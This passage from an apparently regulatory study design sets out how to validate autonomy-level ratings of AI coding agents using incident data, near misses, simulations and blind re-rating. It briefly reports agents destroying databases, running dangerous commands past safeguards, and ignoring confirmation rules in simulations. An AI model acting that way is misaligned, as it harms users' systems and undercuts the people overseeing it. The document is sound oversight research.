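The study should test how well each measure predicts the same later incidents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking agent benchmarks in a similar way, by how well their results predict performance on new tasks, though much of the proposal remains untested. If the level predicts incidents no better than a count of write permissions, the regulator should use whichever is easier to collect and harder to game.

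### Getting the data

No single organisation has all the data a full validation study needs. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. Customers know whether an agent destroyed their database, but they may not keep a record of every command it ran.

A vendor could probably supply enough sessions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people for a study of how people use Claude Code, which is close to the basic requirement of 436,000. Clustering would also be a smaller problem, because each person contributed fewer than two sessions on average. But those sessions cover only one product, and an incident study would need someone to check each suspected incident.

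Letting the vendor run the whole study is quick and protects privacy, but the vendor has an interest in the result. A regulator could demand the raw records, but that would intrude much more on users' privacy. As a compromise, outside researchers could write the analysis in advance and have the vendor run it and return only totals by level, access and type of task. Auditors could then check a sample of the records with the users' consent.

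Comparing the vendor's records with its customers' gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose the vendor finds 40, customers report 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 50. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, so about ten are missing from both. If most of the missing incidents come from unattended agents, the comparison between levels will be biased.

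Public incident reports can't fill this gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts can't be used to estimate how common incidents are or to judge whether controls work, partly because people seldom report when a control works.

### Near misses and simulated tasks

Near misses, such as dangerous commands that someone stopped in time, could make the study much smaller. If they are 20 times as common as incidents, 65 of them would take about 22,000 sessions. However, safeguards turn incidents into near misses, so a well-protected agent may have more of them. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 dangerous commands, and their safeguards work about as well as those in Anthropic's approval experiment:

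| Safeguard | Near misses | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Approval prompts | 14 | 86 |
| Automated check | 89 | 11 |

The agent with the most near misses does the least harm, so the validator should record every dangerous attempt, whether or not anything stopped it, and report separately how many succeeded.

Simulated tasks can create situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. They can show whether an agent really stops for approval, or whether removing a prompt changes what it does. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) used the earliest 80% of the cases in a business process to predict how a simulated agent would handle the rest. At one setting, it predicted that 67.5% of the steps the agent took alone would be correct, and 63.7% were. When the settings let the agent involve people 1.90 times per case instead of 3.02, the share of cases it completed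 safely fell from 55.6% to 45.2%.

But simulations can't show how often real users meet dangerous situations or how carefully they read requests. They may also leave out whole areas of use. *The Agent Incident Registry* sorts agents into 12 kinds of deployment, and the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks, cover only three. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that agents in a simulation may ignore rules that would apply in real use, such as a requirement for user confirmation. Reading the logs can reveal this when the final score doesn't. If simulated tasks and real sessions rank the same agents differently, the validator should trust the simulation only for the behaviour it directly tested.

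### Re-rating after the rule takes effect

Once the supervisor rule applies, the validator should draw a new sample and rate it blind. It is safer to do this twice, early on to catch vendors that relabel their products at once, and again later to catch slower changes in design. The validator should compare both samples with a baseline from before the rule was announced.

The validator should hide about 30 files from the original study among the new ones. If raters now give those unchanged files higher levels, the raters have become stricter, and the validator must allow for this before concluding that agents have changed.

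This stage should also examine the rule's other effects. To avoid hiring supervisors, companies might add approval prompts until each programmer sees hundreds a day. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so the rule could lower the ratings while making supervision worse.

### When the results expire

Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly their evaluations of the interviewing agent went out of date. Between evaluations, the agent's reliability typically moved by about 0.086 standard deviations a week for reasons that the company's records of software changes didn't explain. Their formula for how long an evaluation stays useful is

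weeks = (D² − P) / q.

D is the size of a change that would matter, P is the variance of the latest estimate, and q is the variance each week adds. They set D at 0.20, the largest change they had seen around a software release. P was about 0.003 and q about 0.0074. These values give roughly five weeks.

The plausible range was 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement came in a single jump. The figure describes one agent's reliability, not autonomy levels in general. But it suggests that a regulator can't rely only on vendors' reports of updates to decide when to retest.

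How people use a product can change just as fast. Anthropic says the share of Claude Code users with their own rules for allowing commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, the share would rise by 26 points during a six-month study. The company also changed the default permission mode in August 2026, and in October announced a similar change for most of its other Claude apps. A study that ran from June to November would have mixed data from several versions of the product.

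A short study of many deployments is therefore better than a long study of a few. The 8,670 deployments could supply 100 sessions each in five weeks if people used each one about four times per working day. The validator should log changes to the model, settings and safeguards throughout, and separate results from before and after any major change.

The study's results would go out of date at different rates. The finding that raters agree may hold for years if the rules and the kind of evidence stay the same. A deployment's level holds only until someone changes its permissions, and software can check for such changes every day. The incident rate for a level holds only while agents, safeguards and users resemble those in the study. To update the comparison every three months, the regulator would need about 145,000 new sessions a month, or about 290,000 with the clustering assumed earlier.
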